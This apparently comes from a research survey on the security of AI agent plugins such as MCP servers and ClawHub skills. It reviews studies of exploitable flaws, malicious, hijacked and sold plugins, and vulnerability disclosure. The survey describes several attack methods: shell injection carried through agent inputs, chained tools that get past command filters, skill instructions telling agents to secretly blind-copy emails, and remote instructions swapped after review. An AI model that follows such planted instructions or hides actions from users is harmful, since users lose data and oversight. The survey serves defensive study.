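A server can be unsafe even if each of its tools looks reasonable. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones. The command tool checks only the text of the command, so an attacker can use the file tool to save a script containing a forbidden command, then ask the command tool to run the script.

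Their scanner, SCAN-MCP, looks for such combinations as well as for flaws in single tools. It produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers, and 8,422 of the reports involved more than one tool. For a random sample of 100 servers, analysts tested all 150 reports in an isolated virtual machine and reproduced 124. Nineteen of these involved combinations of tools, and none of the 19 worked when the analysts called only the last tool in the chain.

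Other scanners were much less precise on the same 100 servers. Analysts confirmed 27 of 141 reports from Semgrep, a general code checker, and 70 of 191 from Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. A language model that just read the raw code was right in 64 of 126 reports. However, AI-Infra-Guard found 43 real flaws that SCAN-MCP missed.

Zha and colleagues do not estimate the total number of flaws in these servers. Applying the 83% rate to all 27,123 reports would give more than 22,000, but that figure would be unreliable. Several reports can describe the same mistake, and the sample had only 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 in the full collection. The analysts also called the tools directly, whereas an attacker who can only plant text in a web page would first have to get a model to make the same calls.

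### Reachable flaws

Flaws in dependencies can rarely be exploited. Li and colleagues traced whether text from the agent could reach the vulnerable function in each outdated package, and it could in only 47 of the 1,555 skills (3.0%). Many skills never load the package, and others use a different part of it. Even among the 47, most of the flaws would be of little use to an attacker, such as one that sends a PDF reader into an endless loop. Only five involved a serious flaw, such as one that lets an attacker run code or bypass a login.

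Flaws in the skills' own code were far easier to exploit than flaws in their dependencies. In a sandbox, Li and colleagues fed hostile but harmless input directly to the skills and exploited 21 of 22 flaws in the skills' own code, but none of the 14 dependency flaws they tried. They chose the cases to cover different types of flaw, so these results don't give a rate for the whole registry. The test shows that flaws in the skills' own code can usually be exploited once hostile input reaches them, but it didn't measure how often an agent would deliver that input.

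To test whether attackers could deliver commands through outside content, researchers ran 200 flagged skills, chosen at random, with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. They hid a harmless command in content the agent had to process, such as the destination field of a travel request. The command ran in 97 of the 200 skills.

Reviewers had found no real flaw in 56 of these 97 skills. An agent starts a skill by typing a command line that includes the inputs, and a program called a shell interprets that line. If an input contains text in a certain form, the shell first runs that text as a command and puts the result in its place. The right kind of quotation marks prevents this, but the agent had left them out in 95 of the 97 cases, so the attacker's command ran before the skill started.

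In a control experiment, Li and colleagues reran the 97 successful attacks, once with the shell and once with a tool that starts a program directly and passes its inputs as plain text. With the shell, 92 attacks worked again, but without it only ten did, all against skills whose flaws the reviewers had confirmed. So the attacks exploited a skill's own flaw in ten of the 200 flagged skills (5%), or ten of the 70 in that sample with a confirmed flaw. The true number may be a little higher, because another 18 skills stopped only because a package was not installed.

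A maintainer can't fix the larger problem by repairing a skill, because the attack never reaches the skill's code. The host's developer can prevent most of it by changing how the agent starts programs. The exact rates would probably differ with newer models. In the researchers' test on five skills, GPT-4o refused inputs that were obviously code, but Li and colleagues expect even stronger models to pass along hostile values that look ordinary.

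*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang et al., 2026) counted only flaws that could be exploited through an agent. Its system searched 39,884 repositories for three types of flaw in MCP servers: command injection, server-side request forgery, and path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. For each suspicious piece of code, the system wrote a prompt, tested it on an agent, and used the agent's behavior to revise the prompt and get closer to the dangerous operation. It found 106 previously unknown flaws, or about 0.3 per 100 repositories.

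Zha and colleagues confirmed 124 flaws in 100 servers, more than 400 times the rate Sun and colleagues found. Zha and colleagues counted more types of flaw, called the tools without an agent and took most of their servers from marketplaces. Sun and colleagues also left out tools whose purpose is to run commands, because they did not consider running a command a flaw in those tools. Both figures can be accurate, but the lower one better reflects what an outsider could exploit by planting text.

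#### Servers that anyone can call

An attacker can reach a remote MCP server directly, without going through an AI agent, if the server accepts requests from anyone. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found 640 such servers live in July 2026 and tested 414 of them with an automated tool. After manual checks, 68 vulnerabilities remained. One server let strangers insert their own text into a database query. Another would fetch any address on request, apparently including its cloud provider's internal service for credentials. The evidence that it reached this service is indirect, because Padilla retrieved no data and relied on timing. A request to the service took 11.9 seconds, while a comparison request took 0.3.

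Of the 414 servers in the study, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. In the discussion, Padilla calls these servers "unauthenticated", but a server without OAuth can still require an API key or a bearer token. A separate count from the third of four search rounds found that anyone could call the tools of 106 of 464 servers (23%) without a credential. That count leaves out servers with useless protection, and Padilla reports that tokens were often predictable or empty.

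Both percentages probably overstate the problem for remote servers as a whole. Padilla's search counted only servers that answered an opening request from an unknown client, so it left out those with the strictest access control. Also, 193 of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in the third round were gone three days later, which suggests that many were experiments or test copies.

| Study | Plugins scanned | Alerts | Held up when checked | How the researchers checked |
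|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, dependencies | 3,128 skills | 1,555 skills | 47 skills | Traced the agent's input to the vulnerable function |
| Li and colleagues, own code | 48,682 skills | 848 skills | 315 skills | Read the code |
| Li and colleagues, live agent | 200 flagged skills | 200 skills | 10 skills | Attacked through an agent, without a shell |
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 MCP servers | 42 servers | Not checked | None |
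| Kraishan | 14,353 MCP servers | 2,183 servers | 165 of 294 sampled alerts | Read the code |
| TrendAI | 19,077 repositories | 17,558 findings | 93 of 2,287 sampled findings | AI agent, then people |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 MCP servers | 27,123 reports | 124 of 150 sampled reports | Called the tools in a virtual machine |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | – | 106 flaws | Attacked through an agent |
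| Padilla | 414 live servers | – | 68 flaws | Manual checks, with test attacks for the severe ones |

### Whether small plugins are worse

There is little evidence that popular plugins are safer, even though more people look at them, and some evidence suggests they are less safe.

TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* matched the results of the company's earlier sweep with directory data for 9,695 MCP servers. It counted 4,982 issues in 2,259 servers, excluding servers whose only problem was a lack of authentication. The average number of issues per server hardly changed with the number of GitHub stars and was about the same for servers with and without a directory's verification badge. TrendAI concludes that popularity does not indicate security.

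The averages cover only servers with at least one issue, so the data do not support quite that strong a conclusion. They show that a flawed popular server has about as many issues as a flawed obscure one, but not whether popular servers are less likely to have a flaw. The issues are also mostly alerts. TrendAI calls them "confirmed", but they affect 23% of the servers, and its own highest estimate of repositories with exploitable flaws was 8.6%.

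Kraishan's census covers servers with and without alerts, so it allows a more direct comparison. Star count alone had no clear relationship with the number of alerts. After adjusting for code size, age and a few other properties, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of stars (nearly a tripling, if the logarithm is natural) was associated with 22% lower odds of a high-severity alert. Larger and older servers had higher odds, partly because more code gives a scanner more chances to find something.

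A better warning sign was a change in what a server advertised, such as its description or web address, while its name and other identifiers stayed the same. Servers with such a change had almost three times the odds of a high-severity alert.

On ClawHub, the flawed skills were slightly more popular than the rest. Li and colleagues found at least one confirmed risk in 381 skills, counting reachable dependency flaws, flaws in the skills' own code and leaked credentials. These skills had a median of 1,154 downloads, compared with 1,041 for the whole registry, and 13.6% of them were in the top tenth by downloads. They were also more popular than unflagged skills that contain code, so the many text-only skills do not explain the difference. Copies of the registry inflate download counts, but installation counts showed the same pattern. Popular skills may do more, and so have more places for a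 mistake.

There is less evidence on whether plugins with few maintainers have more flaws. The scan by Hasan and colleagues included 61 servers from the companies behind the products they connect to, and SonarQube reported no vulnerabilities in any of them. This suggests that an organisation's backing helps, although these servers also had less code than most of the others. On ClawHub, skills by authors who had published at least three were somewhat less likely to raise an alert, even after adjusting for size. Neither result compares one-person plugins with team-run ones, so whether lone maintainers write less secure code remains largely untested.

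Some of the confirmed flaws are in widely used projects. Sun and colleagues found one in bytebot, an agent with about 11,000 stars that operates a computer for its user. Its file-writing tool put the file's location into a command that ran with full administrator rights, so a crafted location could give an attacker control of the container, the isolated environment in which bytebot runs. The 381 ClawHub skills with a confirmed risk had 529,181 downloads in total, and the registry still listed 83% of the skills six months after the first scan.

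## Plugins that are malicious, hijacked or sold

The flaws described so far were mistakes that an outsider had to find and exploit. With a malicious plugin, the attacker controls the code and needs no such mistake. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called math-calculator that does arithmetic but also connects to a fixed internet address and lets whoever is there run commands on the user's machine. The travel-booking skill on ClawHub that didn't check city names could also let a stranger run commands, but only because its author was careless.

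A deployer can usually fix a vulnerability by updating the plugin, but an update from a hostile maintainer may add more malicious code. In that case, the deployer has to remove the plugin and replace every credential it could read.

### Signs of intent

Researchers cannot observe intent, so they infer it. Liu and colleagues call a skill malicious if it behaves in one of six harmful ways, such as collecting credentials without permission, and if the way it does so points to deliberate abuse.

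The most useful sign of a malicious skill is behaviour that its documentation leaves out. Of the 157 skills the researchers confirmed as malicious, 115 did something that readers could not have inferred from the public description. Nearly half of these hidden features were connections to undocumented network addresses. Only 15 of the 157 disguised their code.

A combination of behaviours can also suggest that a plugin is malicious. Backup tools send data out, and tools that use paid services read keys, so neither behaviour is strong evidence alone. The two occurred together in 58 of the malicious skills, and skills that collected credentials had about twice the odds of also sending data out as skills that did not.

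Some skills contain instructions for the agent to hide its actions from the user. One email skill included an instruction to blind-copy an outside address on messages with several recipients, without asking the user or mentioning it, which a careless developer would have no reason to write.

Repetition is weaker evidence of malice, because people copy mistakes too. One author put the same list of packages into 40 skills. But a single publisher made 85 of the 157 malicious skills, each posing as a different brand, and all 85 shared 26 identical lines. The template included a promise that the skill never transmitted credentials, but its instructions directed the agent to download and run outside code.

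The researchers then ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated containers that held fake passwords and keys, and watched for any that sent these credentials out. Two reviewers examined each of the 762 that did something suspicious. Most of the 605 they did not confirm as malicious were ordinary tools with a legitimate reason to handle secrets or probe systems, such as password managers.

### Four routes

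An attacker can publish an imitation under a familiar name, add malicious code to an update of a useful plugin, take over an abandoned account, domain or repository, or buy a plugin from its owner.

#### An imitation under a familiar name

Besides skills, ClawHub lists a smaller catalogue of packages that run code, called plugins. A package's name can begin with a scope, a prefix such as @openclaw/ that identifies the publisher. In June 2026 the security company Manifold Security found 23 packages under @openclaw/ or @clawhub/ that belonged to unrelated accounts. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) explains that ClawHub's rules required a scope to match its owner, but ClawHub had not enforced them consistently. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* traces the enforcement gap to previously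 published packages.

According to HEAL Security, several of the packages could make payments or run commands on the user's machine. Manifold told ClawHub about them on 17 June, and by 19 June ClawHub had unlisted all 23 and set up a way to dispute a name.

Manifold read the code of all 23 and found nothing malicious, so this case has no known victims. Some authors may have used the prefix only to show that their package works with OpenClaw. But anyone who saw @openclaw/security-gate could reasonably assume that OpenClaw had made it. A skill's name is even weaker evidence of origin. Of the 1.43 million skills that *Skills Are Not Islands* analysed, 58.73% shared a name with another skill, though many of those are probably plain copies.

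Other imitators have delivered real malware. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes more than 230 skills that appeared on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February 2026. They posed as cryptocurrency trading bots and social media tools, and their documentation tricked people into installing a password stealer.

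Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) covers a larger operation on GitHub, with about 7,600 malicious repositories. More than 800 of these posed as skills or MCP servers, and they appeared over 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues. Island reports 14 million downloads for the whole operation, which is little help in estimating how many people installed a fake AI plugin.

#### A useful plugin that turns malicious

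The npm package postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. It copied the name and code of a server that Postmark had published on GitHub. Its first fifteen versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16, from September 2025, added one line of code that sent the package's author a blind copy of every email.

The mail still arrived, and neither the sender nor the recipients could see the extra address. The package needed permission to send email anyway, so the change required no new access.

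Koi Security, the company that exposed the package, put its downloads at about 1,500 a week. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that a fifth of those downloads led to active use. The author deleted the package from npm after the discovery, which prevented new installations but did not affect copies already running.

Attackers were using the same method on skills in 2026. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs, a security research group, found cloned skills to which attackers later added code that steals credentials. One family of clones had 1.7 million downloads, though download counts are a weak measure of use.

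#### A takeover of an abandoned address

Many skill listings only point to a GitHub repository, and the installer fetches whatever is there. If the repository's owner changes their account name, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one. Checkmarx, a security company, describes how a stranger can then register the old account name and create a repository with the old repository's name. GitHub then drops the redirect, and everyone who uses the old address gets the stranger's code.

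GitHub blocks this if the repository had more than 100 clones (downloaded copies) when the account changed its name, so many little-used projects are not protected.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that 925 skills used by 134,000 agents were open to this kind of hijacking through their repositories. AIR uses the word "hijacked", but it presents the case alongside its own demonstrations, so the figure is safer to read as a count of agents exposed than of victims. The number of people affected may also be smaller, since one person may run several agents. AIR sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to choose the most alarming way of counting.

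A remote MCP server's address is a domain name, which can change hands. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, October 2026), a survey by Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of the security company OX Security, covered 15,465 servers listed in five registries and found 5,095 different host names behind them. About 117 of these (2.3%) no longer led anywhere, and six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner would receive requests from every agent still configured to use the address. The registry entry would not change, so a search for changed addresses like Kraishan's would not reveal the takeover.

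Six of the 5,095 host names is a small share, about one in 850. Another 0.45%, or about 23, used consumer tunnelling services, which give a program on a personal computer a public address, so these servers probably run on somebody's home network. OX also found that 15.6% of host names were outside the United States, but location alone is poor evidence of risk.

OX found no vetting in the marketplaces it examined, where anyone can write and publish a server. OX wrote the article reporting this and sells security products, so it has an interest in stressing the lack of vetting.

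#### A sale to a hostile buyer

The documented case concerns ordinary WordPress plugins, not AI plugins. *Protect The Shire* (2026), a post on WordPress.org, says that the owners of a group of plugins called Essential Plugins sold them without knowing that the buyer had malicious intent. It does not say how many sites were affected.

The buyer of a plugin gets its name, its reviews and the right to send updates to every site that runs it. According to the post, developers are on their own once their plugin is in the directory. Until 2026 the update system sent out each release as soon as the developer published it, so a buyer could put new code on existing sites without persuading anyone to install anything.

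WordPress.org responded to this and similar attacks elsewhere by holding each new release for up to 24 hours before automatic updates deliver it. This gives reviewers time to check the release, but it also delays security fixes by up to a day. The attack method isn't specific to WordPress, and someone who bought a one-person AI plugin with many users would get the same access.

| Route | Documented case | What the attacker controls | Known reach |
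|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 23 packages under official ClawHub scopes, June 2026 | A new plugin with a trusted-looking name | No known victims |
| Malicious update | postmark-mcp, September 2025 | A plugin the attacker already maintains | About 300 organisations, by Koi's estimate |
| Takeover | 925 skills counted by AIR, 2026 | The address from which others install | 134,000 agents, by AIR's count |
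| Sale | Essential Plugins for WordPress, 2026 | A plugin bought from its owner | No published count in *Protect The Shire* |

### What a check at installation misses

A deployer who checks a plugin once, before installing it, has a fair chance of catching an imitation, because the wrong owner or the hostile code is already visible. In the other three routes, the plugin was sound when the deployer checked it, and somebody changed it later. A single check then protects only people who install after the change. For a plugin that changes as often as AI Engine, a careful reading of the code is out of date within a week.

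The usual defense is to pin a plugin to a specific version, but AIR found a flaw in four major coding agents that let the plugin's repository deliver different code from the pinned version.

An imitation can also pass inspection if its harmful part is hosted elsewhere. AIR tested this in June 2026 with a skill called brand-landingpage, which told the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address. The address led to harmless text during review, but AIR replaced the text after the skill had entered a popular marketplace. The new instructions only collected the user's email address. The Hacker News (2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried had rated the skill safe, and that AIR claims to have reached about 26,000 agents, helped by an Instagram advertisement.

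*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the skill's history on GitHub, including the request to add it and the review that approved it. AIR is the only source for the number of agents. The method doesn't depend on that number, however, because a scanner that reads a skill's files cannot judge a web page that its owner rewrites after the scan.

Even material that exists at installation can lie outside the folder that the deployer checks, because a skill can rely on other skills. *Skills Are Not Islands* found that 60–78% of the skill dependencies with security warning signs were reachable only through another skill. It also found copies of a known malicious skill, clawhub1, inside a larger collection. A deployer who read only the main skill would miss them.

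### How many malicious skills there are

Liu and colleagues found 157 malicious skills (0.16%) among 98,380 from two public indexes, skills.rest and SkillsMP, in January 2026. *Agent Skills in the Wild* had flagged 26.1% of skills, but it counted risky patterns regardless of intent.

The 157 confirmed malicious skills are a minimum. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious and classed 1.9% as attacks the sandbox had missed, which would add about 80 across the full set. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that had not run within the sandbox's 60-second limit. If one in 25 such skills across the full set were malicious, the total would roughly double. The researchers did not further examine skills that matched none of the initial search patterns.

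*MalSkills* (2026) found a similar rate by a different method. Its scanner flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills in seven registries, and two of the researchers independently read each flagged skill. They confirmed that 400 were malicious, or 0.27% of all the skills, and 262 of these were in three registries that already had security checks. Reading can catch code that a short test run would not trigger, but it relies more on the reader's judgement of what the code is for.

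Early scans of ClawHub alone gave much higher figures. Snyk examined 3,984 skills, of which 534 raised a critical alert, and human reviewers confirmed 76 (1.9% of the total) as malicious. Its technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), says the team did not have time to review every flagged skill. The 76 also include copies of the same malicious skill republished under a new name or author, so there were fewer than 76 separate attacks among them.

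Koi Security reported the highest share. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites Koi's count of 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub, or 11.9%. However, 335 of them came from one campaign, ClawHavoc. Without it, the share falls to about 0.2%, close to the results of the two broad studies. By mid-February Koi's count had reached 824, in a registry that had grown past 10,700. The security company Antiy counted 1,184 in ClawHub's historical repository, which can include skills no longer available.

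| Study | Skills examined | Flagged | Confirmed malicious | How people confirmed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in two indexes | 4,287 | 157 (0.16%) | Sandbox run, then two reviewers |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 in seven registries | 620 | 400 (0.27%) | Two researchers read each skill |
| Snyk | 3,984 on ClawHub | 534 | 76 (1.9%) | Manual review of some flagged skills |
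| Koi Security, cited by Bhardwaj | 2,857 on ClawHub | – | 341 (11.9%) | Not described by Bhardwaj |

A few prolific attackers can therefore change the rate of malicious plugins in a registry within days. The 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected from ClawHub also came mostly from a few large campaigns. A deployer's own risk depends more on whether a campaign is imitating the kind of tool they are looking for than on the average rate.

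#### Malice in the text file

In the 157 malicious skills, Liu and colleagues found 632 separate harmful elements, such as commands that download outside code. Of these, 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md, the instruction file. Only 8.5% were in scripts, and the rest were mainly in configuration files.

The percentage counts elements, not skills, and 370 of the 632 elements come from the publisher of the 85 brand imitations, so one person's template may explain much of the result. The percentage also doesn't mean that most of the attacks work by manipulating the model. The categories for manipulating or overriding the agent's instructions, hiding instructions from readers and leaking data through the agent contain 209 elements in all. At least 323 of the 532 elements in the text file must therefore be of more traditional kinds, such as commands to download a program or collect passwords, which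 attackers wrote into the instructions instead of a script.

The text can also be very short. In one case an attacker copied a legitimate 484-line presentation skill and added three lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to the attacker's server. A deployer comparing the two descriptions could not tell the skills apart.

### Plugins that say what they take

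Some plugins openly send data to their author, as many ordinary programs do when they report usage statistics. These plugins lack the most useful sign of malice, undocumented behaviour, but so did 42 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. The reviewers judged those 42 malicious because of what the skills did.

If the page for postmark-mcp had said that its author received a copy of every email, a deployer who read it and installed the package anyway would have been foolish but not deceived. However, few people read such pages, and the deployer's correspondents would not have agreed to the copying.

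It also matters whom a skill's documentation addresses, because SKILL.md is both a description that people can read and a set of instructions for the agent. The text of the email skill that copied messages to an outsider openly described the copying, but the same passage told the agent not to mention it, so this can hardly count as telling the user.

A better test is whether the user learns about the transfer before it happens, in a place where they would normally look, and whether the stated purpose requires the data. AppSec Labs describes a skill called Clawsights, first reported by the security company Datadog, that offered a leaderboard of Claude Code users and took each user's GitHub token on installation. The leaderboard needed only a user name to identify each player, and a token may also let its holder read and change the user's code. Taking the token would therefore be suspicious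 even with a clear notice.

Two further skills fail the test for different reasons. A workflow skill called Flow Nexus sent credentials to a server that it presented as a usage analytics service, which does not need them. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a stock-analysis skill that sent all its requests through an unencrypted intermediary server. Anyone who opened the file could see the server's address, but the user had asked only for market data.

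A plugin that reports modest statistics and discloses this on its installation page would pass, and calling it malware would be unfair to its author. The deployer still has to trust the author to store the data safely, and if the author later sells the plugin, the buyer may get the data too.

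## How flaws are reported and how often they are fixed

Someone who publishes a malicious plugin will not help remove the hostile code, but a maintainer who has made a mistake can usually fix it. Researchers who find such a mistake generally follow coordinated disclosure, reporting the flaw privately to the maintainer and publishing it after a fix or an agreed deadline. Ideally, deployers can install the fix before attackers read about the flaw. A large company has staff for each step, but in a one-person project the maintainer has to read the report, check it, write the fix, release it and warn users.

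### From the finder to the deployer

Someone who finds a flaw first needs a private way to reach the maintainer. Many projects give a contact in a file called SECURITY.md, and GitHub lets maintainers switch on a form for private reports. Padilla, who reported 68 vulnerabilities in live MCP servers, found that most authors were individuals and that many had no SECURITY.md file, security contact or process for handling reports. When a repository did not accept private reports, Padilla opened an issue there instead. Anyone can see issues in a public repository, so a careful finder would leave out the details and ask only for a private contact.

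Someone then has to check that the flaw is real, which has become harder because AI tools make it easy to produce plausible reports in the hope of a reward. Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) describes a significant rise in such "slop" during 2025. A lone maintainer who has to refute each bad report has less time to fix real flaws. Patchstack offers to check reports for plugin developers for free, and more than 1,000 of them use it as their contact for security reports.

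A confirmed flaw needs a CVE identifier so that others can track it, and only certain organisations, including GitHub, can assign one. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, which covers the protocol and its official software libraries, describes the usual process for projects on GitHub. The maintainers handle the report as a private advisory, and GitHub assigns the CVE during that process. If the maintainers never open the report, the finder has to persuade another organisation to assign a CVE or publish the flaw without one.

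The reporter and the maintainer keep the flaw secret until publication, for an agreed period called the embargo. Padilla allowed 90 days from the day the maintainer received notice. The deadline does not move even if the maintainer is ill or has lost interest in the project. Secrecy is difficult in open-source software because a fix becomes visible as soon as the maintainer commits it to a public repository, possibly days before the release that contains it.

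Flaws in shared code need more coordination. The MCP project asks maintainers who receive a report about one official library to check whether the others have the same flaw, so that the fixes can be released together. Nobody does this for the copies of a skill in people's own repositories.

Fixing a flaw often takes substantial work. Shi and colleagues found that repairs to MCP servers changed an average of 203.6 lines of code in 3.3 files. Of the 41 repairs in their sample, four left the flaw exploitable. Such gaps are easy to leave. For example, an attacker could evade Markdownify's address check with a redirect. A second programmer might have noticed the gap, but a lone maintainer usually has nobody to ask except the person who reported the flaw.

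Deployers and attackers learn of a flaw at the same time when it is published, so it matters a great deal when the fix is released. AI Engine's deployers had no time to install a fix before one flaw was published in 2025, and 16 days before another was. Even a prompt fix protects only those who install it. Pinned MCP servers do not receive fixes automatically, and most of the vulnerable dependencies that researchers found in ClawHub skills were still there six months later.

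### WordPress flaws in 2025

The most extensive figures on how flaws are reported and fixed concern WordPress. Patchstack counted 11,334 new vulnerabilities in WordPress software in 2025, 42% more than in 2024. Of these, 91% were in plugins and 9% in themes, which control a site's appearance. Only six were in WordPress itself. Patchstack judged 4,124 (36%) serious enough to need one of its protection rules, and 1,966 (17%) likely targets for automated mass attacks.

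These totals depend on where researchers look. Much of the growth in severe flaws came from a 2025 Patchstack project on paid plugins and themes. Paid plugins normally get less attention because researchers can't easily obtain the code. Open-source plugins may therefore have more published flaws than paid ones partly because anyone can read their code.

For 46% of the vulnerabilities, the developer had not released a fix when the flaw became public. If that share applies to the whole count, about 5,200 flaws became public before deployers had an update to install. Some were presumably fixed later. The figure combines one-person plugins with those of large companies, so it can't be used to tell whether small teams are slower to release fixes.

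Patchstack also measured the time from when it sends out a protection rule, which it does at the moment of publication, to the first attack it observes. It looked at the flaws that attackers targeted most, which together drew about 95% of the attacks it saw on vulnerabilities published that year. About half of the high-impact flaws were attacked within 24 hours.

Patchstack's headline figure, a median of five hours, is much shorter because it weights each flaw by how heavily attackers targeted it. Suppose one flaw drew 60 of every 100 attacks, the first after five hours, while nine others shared the remaining 40 and were not attacked for a week. The weighted median would be five hours, although deployers had a week to deal with nine of the ten flaws. The five-hour figure is a good warning about the few flaws attackers target most, but a poor estimate of the time available to deal with an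 ordinary one.

The headline also calls this the time to "mass exploitation", but the text describes the time to the first attempt, which may be a single probe. Patchstack argues from these figures that site owners can't rely on updates, but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion because it sells protection for sites that haven't yet installed an update. Still, WordPress.org now holds back each release for up to a day, so automatic updates could easily arrive too late if a heavily targeted flaw is made public on the same day as its fix.

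According to Patchstack, only four of the ten vulnerabilities that attackers targeted most in 2025 were from that year. The rest dated from 2023 and 2024, and Patchstack blocked attacks on those older flaws at customers' sites that were still running the old versions.

None of these figures isolate AI plugins, and they do not cover MCP servers or skills. The speed of attack in particular may not carry over, because an attacker can send the same request to every WordPress site on the internet but cannot directly reach an MCP server that runs on someone's laptop.

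### How maintainers of MCP servers respond

Shi and colleagues also followed up the 53 reported vulnerabilities in their sample.

| Maintainer's response | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-priority mitigation | 33 | 62.3% |
| Reply but no mitigation | 9 | 17.0% |
| Low-priority mitigation | 8 | 15.1% |
| No response | 3 | 5.7% |

Maintainers therefore acted on 41 of the 53 flaws. Four of the repairs failed, so 37 flaws, or about 70%, were no longer exploitable. Maintainers rarely failed to reply, and were three times as likely to reply and leave the flaw in place, which suggests that reaching them was not the main obstacle in these projects.

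Maintainers took an average of 37.3 days to repair the 41 flaws they fixed. A few slow cases could account for much of that average, since a single repair that took a year would add about nine days to it, so the typical repair was probably faster. Shi and colleagues count from the first public report, which means an attacker could already have read about the flaw during those days. The unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended, and that average keeps growing while they remain unrepaired.

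The sample very probably makes maintainers look more responsive than they are. Thirty-five of the 53 flaws came from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of CVEs, and the other 18 came from issues in 100 repositories that the researchers picked from the most popular MCP projects. Flaws appear in these sources because somebody found and reported them, and often got an answer. An abandoned server with a dozen users is unlikely to appear in either source.

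The live servers Padilla studied are closer to the long tail of small plugins, but less is known about whether their flaws were fixed. All 68 vulnerabilities became GitHub advisories over about ten weeks. When Padilla wrote up the study, 19 were public and 49 were under embargo, with a batch due for release in October 2026. The number of public advisories doesn't show how many flaws were fixed, because Padilla published each one either when the maintainer acknowledged it or when the embargo ran out. The three cases that the study describes in detail were all fixed. Some individual developers fixed a flaw within 24 hours, others did not answer for weeks, and some had abandoned repositories whose servers were still running.

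Padilla promised to publish full response rates and repair times but does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026. Those numbers will be hard to interpret because many of the servers run only briefly. Padilla notes that a server that disappears after a report may return at a new address with the same flaw.

### The dispute over MCP's local transport

Coordinated disclosure works poorly when the two sides disagree about whether a flaw exists. In January 2026, OX Security reported to Anthropic what it considered a critical vulnerability in MCP, and Anthropic answered that the software was working as intended.

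The dispute concerns stdio, the method a host uses to talk to an MCP server on the same machine. The host passes a command to an MCP software library, which runs it to start the server. The host and server then exchange messages through standard input and output. The library does not check what the command does. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that if the command starts something other than an MCP server, the library returns an error, but only after running the command.

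A deployer who writes the command for an MCP server in their own configuration file could have run it anyway. The risk comes from hosts that accept the command from someone else. LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM for building AI applications, lets users add an MCP server by entering a command on a settings page. Any visitor could get a session token and use that page, so anyone who could reach a LangFlow server could take it over. OX found more than 915 LangFlow servers on the public internet.

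Hiding the option to add local MCP servers did not always help. Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote MCP servers in its interface, but Letta's own servers still accepted local ones. OX altered a request in transit and ran a command on Letta's servers. OX also planted instructions that led the coding assistant Windsurf to add a hostile MCP server to its own configuration file. Windsurf then ran the attacker's command without asking the user.

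OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic. OX suggested that developers should list the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list. Failing that, OX suggested, the library could require a setting that marks arbitrary commands as unsafe. Anthropic declined, saying that running the command is an explicit part of how such servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "expected".

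The MCP project's security policy takes a similar view of local servers. It notes that a malicious server can already run any code because the host has started it, and that stdio is not a sandbox. However, this passage is about attacks between a host and a server, while in OX's cases an outsider decides what the host starts.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable. Most programming languages have a function that starts another program, and developers do not usually call that function a vulnerability. Only the application can check whether a command came from its owner or from a stranger. The makers of LangChain and FastMCP, two widely used toolkits that build on the same mechanism, gave OX much the same answer.

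OX's tests also show that a simple filter would achieve little. Flowise and Upsonic, two tools for building agents, already allowed only a few commands, including npx, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages. OX got past both filters by putting its command in the options of a permitted command. Allowing only a fixed list of complete commands would be much stronger, but it could not work for a product that lets users add new servers.

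Many separate teams made the same mistake. Besides its own findings, OX lists five CVEs with the same cause that other researchers reported in 2025 and 2026. Since so many developers misuse the function, its design is probably part of the problem, and a setting with "unsafe" in its name would have been easy to add. The MCP project's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, a proposal for hosts that install servers with one click, warns of a related danger: these hosts can run commands without the user seeing them.

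OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* counts everything that uses the libraries, including programs that only ever start one fixed command and so give an outsider nothing to change. OX also sells a product that detects this pattern in code. The commands it ran on six live platforms are much better evidence of real danger than these totals.

On balance, "vulnerable" is too strong a word for the library itself, but Anthropic could have made the mistake harder to make. Because it refused, each project had to fix the problem separately, with uneven results. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* and the company's other pages record the following outcomes, among others.

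| Product | How an attacker's command got in | CVE | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Signed-in user adds a server | CVE-2026-30623 | Fixed in version 1.83.7 |
| Bisheng | Anyone registers, then adds a server | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched |
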